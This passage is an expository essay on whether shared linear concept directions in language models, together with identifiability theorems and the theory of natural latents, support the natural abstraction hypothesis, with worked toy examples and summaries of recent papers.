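# Identifiable Linear Structure in Language Models as Evidence for Natural Abstractions

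## The claim that language models converge on natural concepts

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a passage continues. It represents words as vectors, lists of numbers that one can add and subtract, and these vectors form regular patterns. For example, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Nobody programs these patterns in, and similar ones appear in many models. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) find it puzzling that the patterns recur, because two models can make exactly the same predictions with quite different vectors.

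Researchers dispute what the recurrence shows about the world. Some read it as a sign of natural abstractions, which are summaries of parts of the world that a wide range of learners would come to use because of how the world is structured. On that reading, separately built models arrive at the same concepts largely because they learn about the same world. A more modest reading attributes the recurrence to regularities in the text. English speakers form superlatives in a regular way and use them in regular settings, so models that learn from much the same English pick up the same patterns.

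### How a model turns vectors into predictions

Models read and predict tokens, which are often whole words and often only pieces of words. LLaMA-2-7B, a model from Meta that appears in many of the experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 of them. Given a stretch of text x, a model computes a single vector f(x), the embedding of x. It also holds one fixed vector g(y), the unembedding, for each token y that might come next. In LLaMA-2-7B these vectors have 4,096 entries each. To score a candidate token the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives the dot product f(x)·g(y). It then turns the scores into probabilities:

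p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y)) over the vocabulary, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Since Z(x) is the same for every candidate y, p(y|x) is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). The last step of a standard language model has this simple form, however complicated the computation that produces f(x).

A toy model has two-entry vectors and three tokens. The text so far is "Of this year's exams, Monday's was the", and its embedding is f(x) = (1, 2).

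| Token y | g(y) | f(x)·g(y) | exp(f(x)·g(y)) | p(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
| easiest | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.84 |
| lucky | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

If the text is instead "Monday's exam was very", with embedding (1, −1), the scores become 1, 0 and 0, and "easy" is the most likely word, with a probability of 0.58.

The difference g("easiest") − g("easy") is (0, 1). Z(x) cancels when we divide the probability of "easiest" by that of "easy", so the logarithm of the ratio is f(x)·(0, 1). This is 2 in the first context, so "easiest" is about 7.4 times as likely as "easy". In the second it is −1, so the ratio is about 0.37. If we add a fourth token, "luckiest", with the unembedding (0, 1), its difference from "lucky" is also (0, 1). The toy model's probability ratio of "luckiest" to "lucky" will therefore equal its ratio of "easiest" to "easy" in every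 context.

In real models the two differences usually have unequal lengths, and then the log-ratios are proportional, with the same constant in every context. Marconato and colleagues prove the converse, that if the log-ratios are proportional in this way, the differences must be parallel, at least in the part of the space that affects predictions. Parallel unembeddings are therefore a fact about the probabilities of text. The same relation could hold among four random strings of characters, because the algebra does not require the strings to mean anything. Where it holds among real words, Marconato and colleagues think it likely reflects regularities in what people write. The formula does not show whether those regularities have a source beyond the writing.

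### Three senses of "linear representation"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a concept as any factor that one can change in isolation. For example, one can change a sentence's language from French to English without changing its meaning, or its subject from a man to a woman without changing its language. Pairs of words that differ only in one factor, such as "king" and "queen", specify the corresponding concept. A concept direction is a direction in a model's vector space along which the concept varies.

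Researchers had been using "linear representation" for three different things, which Park and colleagues separate:

- **Subspace.** All the differences for a concept ("queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man") lie along one line in the vector space.
- **Measurement.** A linear probe, meaning a weighted sum of the entries of the embedding, gives the log-odds that the concept takes one value and not the other, for instance that the output will be in French.
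- **Intervention.** Adding a fixed vector to the embedding changes the concept in the output, say from English to French, and leaves other concepts alone.

Park and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, if the word pairs for a concept all differ along one direction, that direction also works as a probe and corresponds to a vector that works as an intervention. The probe result follows from the same log-ratio calculation as in the toy model. Finding the intervention vector requires choosing a geometry, because training does not determine which directions are perpendicular. They chose one in which concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, are perpendicular, and estimated it from the spread of the unembeddings across the vocabulary. A probe fitted to data may still differ from the direction that word pairs give. For example, if French text were disproportionately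 about men, a probe fitted to detect French would partly measure maleness.

The experiments covered 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B. For each word pair, Park and colleagues estimated the concept direction from the remaining pairs and measured how far the held-out pair's difference pointed along it, using 100,000 random word pairs for comparison. The differences aligned with the estimated direction for every concept except the relation of a thing to its part ("bus", "seats"). The adjective-to-superlative result rested on only nine pairs, because the method needs words that are single tokens. In the probing test, the French-to-Spanish direction separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while the male-to-female direction did not. To test intervention, they added increasing amounts of the male-to-female vector on prompts such as "Long live the", where the model's top prediction was "king". "Queen"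 became the top prediction, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. The relative probability of "king" and the capitalized "King" barely changed.

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the method to three other models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-4B, using 28 pairs of European languages and three further concepts. The male-to-female concept again separated cleanly. Most language pairs separated partially, and closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish separated more weakly, though still better than chance. Adding the vectors shifted the odds of individual words but gave limited control over the text the models then generated, so the intervention sense has weaker support than the other two.

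Of the 27 concepts in the LLaMA-2 experiment, 17 concern the form of words (plurals, tenses, suffixes, capital letters), four concern the difference between two languages, and one concerns how common a word is. The other five concern things outside language (size, sex, color, parts and capital cities), and the one clear failure is among them. There is good evidence that concept directions exist, but the best-documented ones are largely about language itself, which makes it harder to infer the structure of the world from them.

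### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The usual version of the interpretation that attributes this convergence to the world comes from John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. His *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides the hypothesis into three parts.

Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system can contain all the information about it that is relevant far away. Wentworth's example in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, is a water bottle. The bottle contains roughly a mole of particles, but six numbers, plus a few more for the lid, describe its position well enough for most purposes. Noise wipes out nearly all other information about the particles before it can affect anything far away. Wentworth also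 argues that something like abstractability must hold fairly often for science to work as it does.

Human compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in daily thought and speech. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. Part of the case for a bias toward certain concepts is how quickly children learn words. There are astronomically many ways to sort images into apples and non-apples, yet a child needs only one or two examples of an apple to learn the word. Wentworth argues in the AXRP interview that the child must therefore already have some sense of what sort of thing a word is likely to refer to.

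If the hypothesis holds, Wentworth expects researchers who look inside neural networks with the right mathematics to find natural abstractions represented there. But Wentworth distinguishes abstraction, which is mostly about the structure of the world, from the internal organization of a trained system, and considers it a separate, non-trivial claim that this organization comes to reflect that structure. Evidence about vectors bears directly only on the internal organization.

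Wentworth proposed a separate test for each claim. To test abstractability, he suggested simulating a physical system in detail and checking whether the information that reaches distant parts is low-dimensional. The test for human compatibility is whether that information matches concepts people recognize. To test convergence, one would train a predictor in a simulated environment whose abstractions are known beforehand, then look for them inside the predictor. After six months, Wentworth reported that the necessary calculations were still intractable. Looking for abstractions in language models is much more convenient but less controlled, because nobody has an independent list of the abstractions behind the training text, and the people who wrote that text already had human concepts.

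*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's program, splits the hypothesis differently. Its universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. Its redundant information hypothesis describes those abstractions mathematically, as functions of information that a system encodes in many places at once. A gear's rotation speed is an example because one can estimate it from any small patch of the metal, whereas the velocity of a single atom can't be estimated from distant patches. Either hypothesis could be false while the other is true. Shared concept directions would be evidence for universality, but they would be little evidence for redundancy unless someone also showed that the concepts are redundantly encoded.

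In this account, universality has four parts: most systems use the same limited set of abstractions, the set is roughly discrete, general-purpose systems can learn all of it, and both humans and machine-learning models use it. For example, someone who has never seen snow quickly learns the concept on encountering it. Concept directions are hardest to reconcile with discreteness. Chan and colleagues note that one could track a weighted sum of a gear's rotation speed and temperature just as well as the two separately, though nobody would call that sum a natural concept. But a vector space with directions for speed and temperature also has a direction for every such sum, and a linear probe can read the sum as easily as either quantity alone. Two models could therefore share an entire vector space without sharing a preferred set of concepts.

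### From shared directions to natural abstractions

The argument from language models to natural abstractions needs five steps:

1. Language models have concept directions.
2. Separately trained models share them.
3. The data distribution, meaning the probabilities with which texts occur in what the models learn from, forces these directions on any model that predicts it well.
4. The directions correspond to variables in the world that produced the text.
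5. Predictors trained on other data would reach the same variables.

Models may have in common the arrangement of concepts relative to one another, but "share" in step 2 cannot mean that their concept vectors contain the same numbers. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) reports near-perfect linear detection of empathy within each of three models, yet the direction from one model was almost useless in another, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.18. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, found common arrangements of concepts across 23 models from six families. *From Stories to Features* (2026) found that the similarities among 1,036 concept vectors were close enough in three models for one model to stand in for another on broad questions. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), however, found only limited and local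 alignment of concepts between model families. How much models share seems to depend on what researchers compare and how.

Step 3 is meant to rule out accidental agreement. Models could agree because their designers use similar architectures and training algorithms, and finding more agreement among such models would not exclude this explanation. Identifiability theorems, which state when models with identical predictions must also have matching vectors, address the problem for models of a single distribution. Step 4 moves from claims about text to claims about the world. The results of Marconato and colleagues do not address this step, since they assume nothing about hidden causes of the text. Other theorems do, including those in Wentworth's later work on natural latents, a formal version of natural abstractions. Step 5 must justify the word "natural", since the hypothesis concerns a wide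 range of learners, not only models trained on internet text. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that capable models of different kinds of data are converging on one representation of reality, is a bold version of this step.

The objections apply to different steps of the argument. Directions may reflect tokenization, because the choice of vocabulary determines which words have a single vector to compare. They may be a by-product of word statistics, since word co-occurrence counts might produce the same geometry without any deeper model of the world. They may reflect human linguistic convention, in which case the models agree because the people who wrote their training text already agreed. Theorems about models of one body of text don't extend to models of another without further assumptions. Even very wide convergence might come from limits and interests that the learners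 share, which would leave open whether the concept is a feature of the world.

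## What the identifiability theorems prove and assume

If the data distribution determines the concept directions of every model that predicts it well, then two such models with identical predictions must have the same directions. Identifiability theorems cover this extreme case of distribution-equivalent models, which give every next token the same probability in every context, even if their internal vectors differ. A feature of a model is identifiable if the predicted distribution determines it up to a stated class of transformations, so that all distribution-equivalent models share it.

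The weights of a neural network are not identifiable, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, gives different weights that compute the same function. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) therefore studies the functions f and g, which produce the embeddings and unembeddings. It proves that, under one condition, the distribution determines both functions up to a linear transformation. The result applies to language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, and to many image classifiers, because they all turn dot products into probabilities in the same way.

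### Linear identifiability

The theorem compares two models whose vectors have the same number of entries, d. It assumes the diversity condition, which requires that a model's embeddings span the whole d-dimensional space and that the differences between its unembeddings do too. The condition concerns differences because adding one fixed vector to every unembedding changes all the scores in a context by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. A model needs at least d + 1 tokens to have d independent differences. Language models have far more than this. LLaMA-2-7B, for example, has almost eight times as many tokens as dimensions.

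The proof extends the log-ratio calculation for "easy" and "easiest":

1. Pick one token as a reference, and d other tokens whose unembedding differences from it are independent. The log-ratio of each token's probability to that of the reference token is the dot product of f(x) with the token's difference.
2. Write the d differences as the rows of a square matrix H. Then Hf(x) is the list of all d log-ratios in the context x.
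3. A distribution-equivalent model has its own f′(x) and H′ but the same log-ratios, so H′f′(x) = Hf(x).
4. H has independent rows and is therefore invertible, so f(x) = H⁻¹H′f′(x). The matrix H⁻¹H′ is the same in every context. It must also be invertible, since otherwise the embeddings f(x) could not span all d dimensions. If we call its inverse A, then f′(x) = Af(x).

In the toy model of "easy", "easiest" and "lucky", the log-ratios to "lucky" were 1 and 3 after the sentence about Monday's exam. Given the unembeddings, (1, 2) is the only embedding that produces both numbers.

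The unembedding differences must be multiplied by the inverse of A's transpose to compensate for A. For example, f(x) = (1, 2) and g(y) = (3, 1) give a score of 3 + 2 = 5. Another model could have f′(x) = (0.5, 4) and g′(y) = (6, 0.5), which also give 3 + 2 = 5. Here A halves the first entry of an embedding and doubles the second, so the first entry of an unembedding doubles and the second halves. If all the vectors of two models differ in this way, no test of their predictions can tell the models apart.

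Parallel differences stay parallel under such a change. In this example, the rule for unembeddings turns (1, 1) and (2, 2) into (2, 0.5) and (4, 1), which still lie along one line and differ by a factor of two. Linear probes also still work, since any weighted sum of the entries of f(x) equals some weighted sum of the entries of f′(x). Angles and lengths can change, however. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but they become (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), which are only about 28 degrees apart. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have equal lengths, but their lengths become 2 and 0.5.

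A model's predictions therefore do not determine whether two concepts have perpendicular directions, or which of two concepts is closer to a third. This is why Park and colleagues had to choose a geometry before they could find intervention vectors. The theorem also does not distinguish natural concepts from arbitrary sums, such as a gear's speed plus its temperature, because both still have directions after multiplication by an invertible matrix. It does guarantee which differences between words are parallel. For example, if "easiest" minus "easy" is parallel to "luckiest" minus "lucky" in one model that meets the diversity condition, it is parallel in every distribution-equivalent model of the same dimension.

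### Models with unused dimensions

Marconato and colleagues generalized the theorem to cover models that fail the diversity condition and models whose vectors have different dimensions. They also give an example of what can go wrong without diversity, in which a model has three tokens with the unembeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). These vectors differ only in their second entry, so the first entry of an embedding adds the same amount to every score and cancels out. The embeddings (1, 2) and (100, 2) both give the three tokens probabilities of about 0.12, 0.87 and 0.02. Marconato and colleagues also bend the first entries of all the embeddings into a wave. This leaves the predictions unchanged, but no linear transformation relates the old embeddings to the new ones.

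Unembedding differences, like embeddings, can have components that don't affect the predictions. Suppose every embedding has the form (a, b, 0) and every unembedding difference has the form (c, 0, e). Their dot product is ac, so only the first of the three dimensions affects the predictions. In general, let F be the span of the embeddings and G the span of the unembedding differences. Projecting G onto F gives a subspace M, which holds the part of the embeddings that affects the predictions. Projecting F onto G gives a subspace N, which holds the part of the unembedding differences that does. M and N always have the same dimension (one in this example), which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity.

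Their main theorem is that two models are distribution-equivalent if and only if they are "extended-linearly equivalent". This means they have the same effective complexity, one invertible linear map relates their embeddings within M, and another relates their unembedding differences within N. The two maps must be matched so that the dot products agree. The models may have vectors of different sizes, and outside M and N their vectors may differ in any way. Roeder and colleagues' theorem is the special case where the vectors have equal size and M and N fill the whole space. Both theorems assume that the models share a token vocabulary and predict the same distribution.

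Effective complexity is therefore a property of the distribution and is the same for every model that produces it. Effective complexity is the rank of a table of log-ratios with a row for every context and a column for every token. The rank is the smallest number of dimensions that can reproduce the table.

### Properties that all or none of the models share

Unembedding differences are parallel within N exactly when their log-ratios are proportional. Distribution-equivalent models have the same log-ratios, so differences that are parallel within N in one model are also parallel within N in all the others, though they may not be parallel outside N.

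This result concerns single tokens. To cover longer texts, Marconato and colleagues define relational linearity, which describes what happens to an embedding when a question follows a text. Their example is the text "All roads lead to Rome" with the question "What is the written language?", to which the likely reply is "English". A model represents a question q linearly if adding it to any text s changes the embedding by a fixed rule:

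f(s followed by q) = Qf(s) + c

The matrix Q and the vector c depend on the question but not on the text. The rule needs to hold only in the dimensions that distinguish the replies of interest.

For example, let g("yes") − g("no") be (1, 0), and suppose that adding "Is the text written in English?" to a text with the embedding (a, b) always produces an embedding whose first entry is 3b − 1. The log-odds of "yes" are then 3b − 1. Since this formula uses only the embedding of the text without the question, it is a linear probe for English. A distribution-equivalent model might embed the same text as (0.5a, 2b). In that model, the log-odds are 1.5 times the second entry, minus 1, so a linear probe still works but needs different weights.

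Marconato and colleagues prove that if one model represents a question linearly, so does every distribution-equivalent model, under two conditions. The dimensions that distinguish the replies must lie within N, and the dimensions of the text's embedding that the rule uses must lie within M. Otherwise, the property might depend on idle dimensions, which another model could distort without changing its predictions. Both conditions hold when the model meets the diversity condition. The conclusion extends to linear probes of this kind and, under further assumptions, to interventions that add a vector to an embedding.

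*All or None* proves that, within the dimensions that matter, models with identical predictions either all have relational linearity or all lack it, but it does not show that any model has it. Relational linearity requires the rule to hold for every possible text, and experiments can test only a sample. The theorem does rule out the possibility that linearity in these dimensions is an accident of a single training run among models with identical predictions.

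An identifiable direction need not correspond to a concept a person would recognize. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with random strings. In a model's vector space, "1fv0sywi" minus "eq2op3te" might be parallel to "tqsqil2h" minus "khdo5zof". This requires only that the log-ratio of the first pair's probabilities be proportional to that of the second pair across contexts. If the strings were product codes, for example, catalogs might favor one code over the other in each pair in the same contexts and to a proportional degree. Every distribution-equivalent model would then have the parallel differences, and the direction would be just as identifiable as the one for superlatives. Relational linearity can also hold trivially. If the question is an instruction to reply "42" whatever the text, the rule can hold with a matrix Q of zeros.

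### Why the plots look so regular

Real models appear more regular than the theorem requires. The theorem guarantees parallel differences between word vectors only within N. Outside N, the vectors could vary enormously without affecting predictions. Researchers often plot word vectors with principal component analysis, which shows them only along the few directions in which they vary most, so if the variation outside N were large, the plots would mostly show that variation. Instead, the plots commonly show parallel differences, which, as Marconato and colleagues observe, suggests that the variation outside N is small.

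They suggest two possible reasons. Developers may happen to choose vector sizes for which the diversity condition holds, which would leave no idle dimensions and make ordinary parallelism identifiable. Alternatively, the architecture or the training algorithm may favor some distribution-equivalent models over others. Roeder and colleagues give the first reason some support by arguing that random initial weights almost always produce unembedding differences that span the space. But vectors can span a space and still extend very little in some directions, and variation in those directions would only slightly affect predictions.

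On either explanation, the distribution alone does not produce the regularity researchers see in the plots, so architecture or training choices must contribute. If training tends to produce tidy models, some of that regularity comes from how people build models rather than from the data.

### Models that almost agree

Separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that whether models with nearly equal predictions have nearly equivalent vectors depends on how one measures the closeness of their predictions.

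The usual measure of the difference between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two language models, it is the average, over tokens drawn from the first model, of the logarithm of the first model's probability divided by the second's. It is zero only if the distributions are equal. Training a language model amounts to reducing the KL divergence between the text's distribution and the model's. Nielsen and colleagues show that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear transformation relates their embeddings.

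Their construction permutes the labels. A small version has two image classifiers with two-entry vectors and four labels. The unembeddings all have length ρ and point in the four compass directions:

| | East | North | West | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | cat | dog | ship | truck |
| Model B | cat | ship | dog | truck |

The embedding of each picture has length 1 and points toward the correct label. For a picture of a cat, both models give "cat" a score of ρ and "truck" a score of 0. Model A gives "dog" 0 and "ship" −ρ, while model B gives "dog" −ρ and "ship" 0. When ρ is 3, both models give "cat" a probability of 0.91, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.13. When ρ is 10, the probability of "cat" exceeds 0.999 and the divergence is below 0.0005. The embeddings are the same for both values of ρ, and no linear transformation turns those of model A into those of model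 B. The embeddings of cats and ships point in opposite directions in model A, and a linear transformation would keep them opposite, but they are at right angles in model B.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of models built in this way and measured their representational similarity with the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear transformation relates the two models' vectors for the same inputs and 0 when the vectors are uncorrelated. As the length of the unembeddings rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

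The construction works because KL divergence weights each log-ratio by the probability of the token. If one model makes "ship" a million times less likely than "cat" and another makes it a billion times less likely, that difference adds almost nothing to the divergence. But the geometry depends on all the log-ratios, including those of very unlikely tokens.

One corollary is that when each distinct input in the training data has only one label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss with vectors that are far from linearly equivalent. Text resembles this case. Izzo (2026) notes in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* that a string of 20 or more tokens is unlikely to occur more than once even in a huge corpus, so the corpus contains a single continuation for most long contexts. But Izzo also finds that language models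 do not simply memorize these continuations. They spread probability over many tokens, which should leave less room for their vectors to differ than the corollary allows.

#### Stricter measures of closeness

Nielsen and colleagues (2025) also define a distance that does guarantee similar vectors when it is small. For each label, they divide the log-probabilities each model gives it by a measure of how much the label's log-ratio to a reference label varies across inputs, then compute how much the difference between the two models varies. They then repeat this with inputs and labels exchanged. Apart from two correction terms with a small weight, the distance is the largest mismatch found, and unlikely labels count as much as likely ones.

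If this distance is at most ε and the vectors have d entries, the dissimilarity between the models' representations is at most 2dε, where zero means a perfect match and one means essentially no match. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2d). This threshold is 0.25 for vectors with two entries but about 0.0001 for vectors with 4,096, so the theorem offers little practical assurance about large language models.

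Nielsen and colleagues looked for the permutation effect in classifiers with two-dimensional vectors, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In one model the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The two models had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. This is good evidence that equally accurate models can have dissimilar vectors. However, the KL divergence between the models was not small (1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other), so the experiment does not test models whose predictions nearly coincide. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes.

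A simulated task gave more encouraging results. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks to sort points in a plane into 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes, with 20 random starts at each of five widths from 16 to 256 neurons per layer. They kept the networks that reached 90% accuracy. Wider networks learned distributions that were closer to each other under the new distance, and their vectors were more similar. The distance also varied less across pairs of wide networks. The vectors appeared to be more similar when the distributions were closer, even where the theorem's bound was too loose to guarantee it.

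Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) use a simpler measure in a follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. To calculate the logit distance between two models, they center each model's scores on zero, add up the squared differences between the two models' scores in each context, average over contexts and take the square root. They prove that a small logit distance implies a high mean canonical correlation, provided that the scores vary enough in every dimension. They also prove that if a linear probe can read a concept from one model, a probe on the other model can read it too, and the logit distance limits that second probe's error.

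KL divergence bounds the logit distance only if no token's probability falls below some floor τ. In that case, the squared logit distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/32,000, so this factor is at least about 14 million. The bound therefore guarantees a squared logit distance below 1 only when the KL divergence is below about 7 × 10⁻⁸. A better proof could not improve the dependence on τ by much.

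Nielsen and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice using distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities. The teacher had learned to recognize 33 kinds of bird in generated pictures, along with 33 attributes such as crest color. Some students minimized KL divergence from the teacher, and others minimized the logit distance or a variant using absolute differences.

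| Model | Accuracy on kind of bird | Accuracy of linear probe for attribute | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| KL student | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Logit student, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Logit student, absolute differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The KL students recognized the birds slightly better than the teacher, but a linear probe on their embeddings predicted the attributes hardly better than guessing, which scores 0.03. This is striking evidence that models can predict well without sharing concept directions. It is an imperfect test of closeness in KL divergence, because the logit students ended up closer to the teacher even by that measure, so the KL students may simply have trained less well. The experiments also did not include language models, which have many more labels than dimensions.

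Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher's scores for very unlikely labels may be noise, which a student that minimizes the logit distance will copy. The inference to natural abstractions has the same problem, because a model's geometry depends partly on its log-ratios for tokens that almost never occur in a given context, and the training text contains little evidence about what those log-ratios should be.

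### How closely language models match their training text

The exact theorems would apply if every model matched the data distribution perfectly, since all the models would then be equivalent, but the output formula prevents a perfect match. An exponential is never zero, so a language model gives some probability to every sequence of tokens, even sequences that never occur in real text. The rank of the table of log-ratios is also limited because the vectors have only d entries. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves that if d is too small for the true distribution, the model must be wrong in some context, however powerful the network that computes the embeddings.

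A model can get the top prediction right despite the bottleneck. According to *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), two dimensions are in theory enough to identify the most likely token in every context and to give its probability to any desired precision. Two models could therefore agree on all their top predictions and still have very different log-ratios for the other tokens.

Izzo measured the actual mismatch in Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public training text. Izzo compared each model's predicted probabilities with how often each token follows the same context in that text. The mismatch is given as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.

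The distance was at most 0.0056 on 20% of a sample that covered a range of context lengths and frequencies. Most of the best matches came from templates and computer code with only one likely continuation. As with the cat pictures in the permutation example, one label has almost all the probability, so agreement on these contexts does little to determine the vectors.

Many of the worst mismatches came from contexts that occur only once or twice, for which text frequencies are poor estimates. But Izzo also found large mismatches for some contexts that occur more than 10,000 times and have many possible continuations. For example, the distance for the 12-billion-parameter model was 0.79 on a code fragment that occurs 14,151 times and ends where a variable name should follow. Among frequent contexts, that model's mismatch had a correlation of 0.81 with the uncertainty of the continuation. Contexts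 with uncertain continuations could constrain the geometry most, because many tokens have appreciable probabilities in them, but the models fit them worst.

The softmax bottleneck does not seem to be the main cause. Izzo fitted unconstrained vectors with 2,560 entries, the size used in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, directly to the text frequencies for about 84,000 contexts. These vectors matched the frequencies far better than any trained model did. The bottleneck might still limit the fit on a larger set of contexts, since training involves about 300 billion predictions.

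Izzo also compared models of the same size that differed in their random initial weights and in the order of the training text. The gap between such models was smaller at larger sizes. For the two larger models, it was smaller than the average gap between a model and the text it had learned from. Izzo interprets this to mean that a given architecture and corpus lead to a typical learned distribution, and that individual training runs vary around it. Noise in the text frequencies accounts for part of the gap between the models and the text, but the result still suggests that some of the agreement between models comes from their common design. Identifiability theorems were supposed to make that explanation unnecessary.

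The theorems do not guarantee that real language models share directions, so researchers have to measure whether they do. Early measurements by Roeder and colleagues point toward convergence. In a simulated classification task designed to meet all the assumptions, the mean canonical correlation between two networks rose to its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. In image models trained on CIFAR-10, similarity increased with the amount of data and with the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192. In four sizes of GPT-2, compared on about 2,000 sentences, the final embeddings were more strongly correlated between models than the vectors from three earlier layers.

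One would expect these results if better predictors had more similar vectors, but the work on KL divergence shows that good prediction alone does not explain them. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) suggest that the way models learn early in training may also contribute. The comparison of layers in GPT-2 points to another limit, which is that the theorems cover only the final embeddings and the unembeddings. Extending them to intermediate layers remains an open problem.

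## Theorems that link learned representations to hidden variables

Step 4 of the argument is that concept directions correspond to variables in the world that produced the text. This step needs theorems about latent variables, because identifiability theorems do not address it. Latent variables are unobserved quantities used in a model to explain observations. For example, room temperature explains why thermometers in opposite corners agree.

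Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two agents who explain the same observations differently must still share a latent variable. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts generate text and ask whether a next-token predictor learns to represent them.

### Mediation and redundancy

A natural latent is a latent variable that meets two conditions for a pair of observables X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two distant chunks of a gas. It mediates between them, meaning that they are independent given its value, so someone who knows the latent learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁. It is also redundant, meaning that each observable alone determines it.

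Temperature is approximately a natural latent for a gas at equilibrium. It is nearly redundant because any one chunk of the gas contains enough molecules to give a precise estimate of it. It also nearly mediates between distant chunks, because collisions between molecules are so chaotic that, once the temperature is known, the motions in one chunk carry almost no information about those in another.

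Each condition is easy to meet alone. A constant is redundant, because its value is known without any data. X₁ mediates between X₁ and X₂, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. Meeting both conditions is much harder, and many pairs of observables have no exact natural latent. Suppose two yes-or-no measurements agree 90% of the time and all four combinations of answers occur. Then only a constant can be computed with certainty from either answer alone, and a constant does not explain why the answers usually agree. In general, an exact natural latent exists only if the observables are independent given some quantity that each of them determines.

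The central theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Let Λ be a mediator and R a redundant variable. For two observables, the exact version has a short proof:

1. Fix a value of Λ. X₁ and X₂ are now independent.
2. Compute R once from X₁ and once from X₂. The two results are also independent.
3. The two results are always equal. Independent quantities can always be equal only if they never vary.
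4. R therefore has a single value for each value of Λ, which makes R a function of Λ.

It follows that a natural latent is a function of every other mediator, and that every redundant variable is a function of the natural latent. Two natural latents for the same observables are functions of each other, so they contain the same information.

In real cases the mediation and redundancy conditions hold only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The mediation error is the dependence that remains between the observables given Λ. The redundancy error is the larger of the two uncertainties about R that remain when only one observable is known. The uncertainty about R given Λ is then at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

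In their worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and records the median, the side that came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. She initially considers every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely. The bias mediates exactly because the flips are independent given the bias. The median is nearly redundant because the two batches almost always have the same one. The medians may differ if the probability of heads is within about 0.03 of one half, and Carol gives that range a probability of about 0.06. The uncertainty about the median is at most one bit there and close to zero elsewhere, so the average should be about 0.06 bits. An exact calculation gives 0.058.

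The theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median. If R is the median of the first batch, that batch determines R exactly and only the second contributes an error, so the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is fairly tight here. However, the median isn't a natural latent. Knowing that heads were in the majority isn't enough to determine how strong the bias is, so the number of heads in one batch still helps to predict the number in the other.

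### When two agents' concepts must match

Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a model of X₁ and X₂. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent will be a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob give X₁ and X₂ the same joint distribution, and that each agent's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ under that agent's own model. The translatability theorem states that Alice has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

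If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so any mediator determines it, including Bob's latent. Conversely, suppose Alice has the guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. The assumption that Alice's latent mediates is necessary, as a commenter on the online version of *Natural Latents* points out, because a constant is also a function of anything Bob might use.

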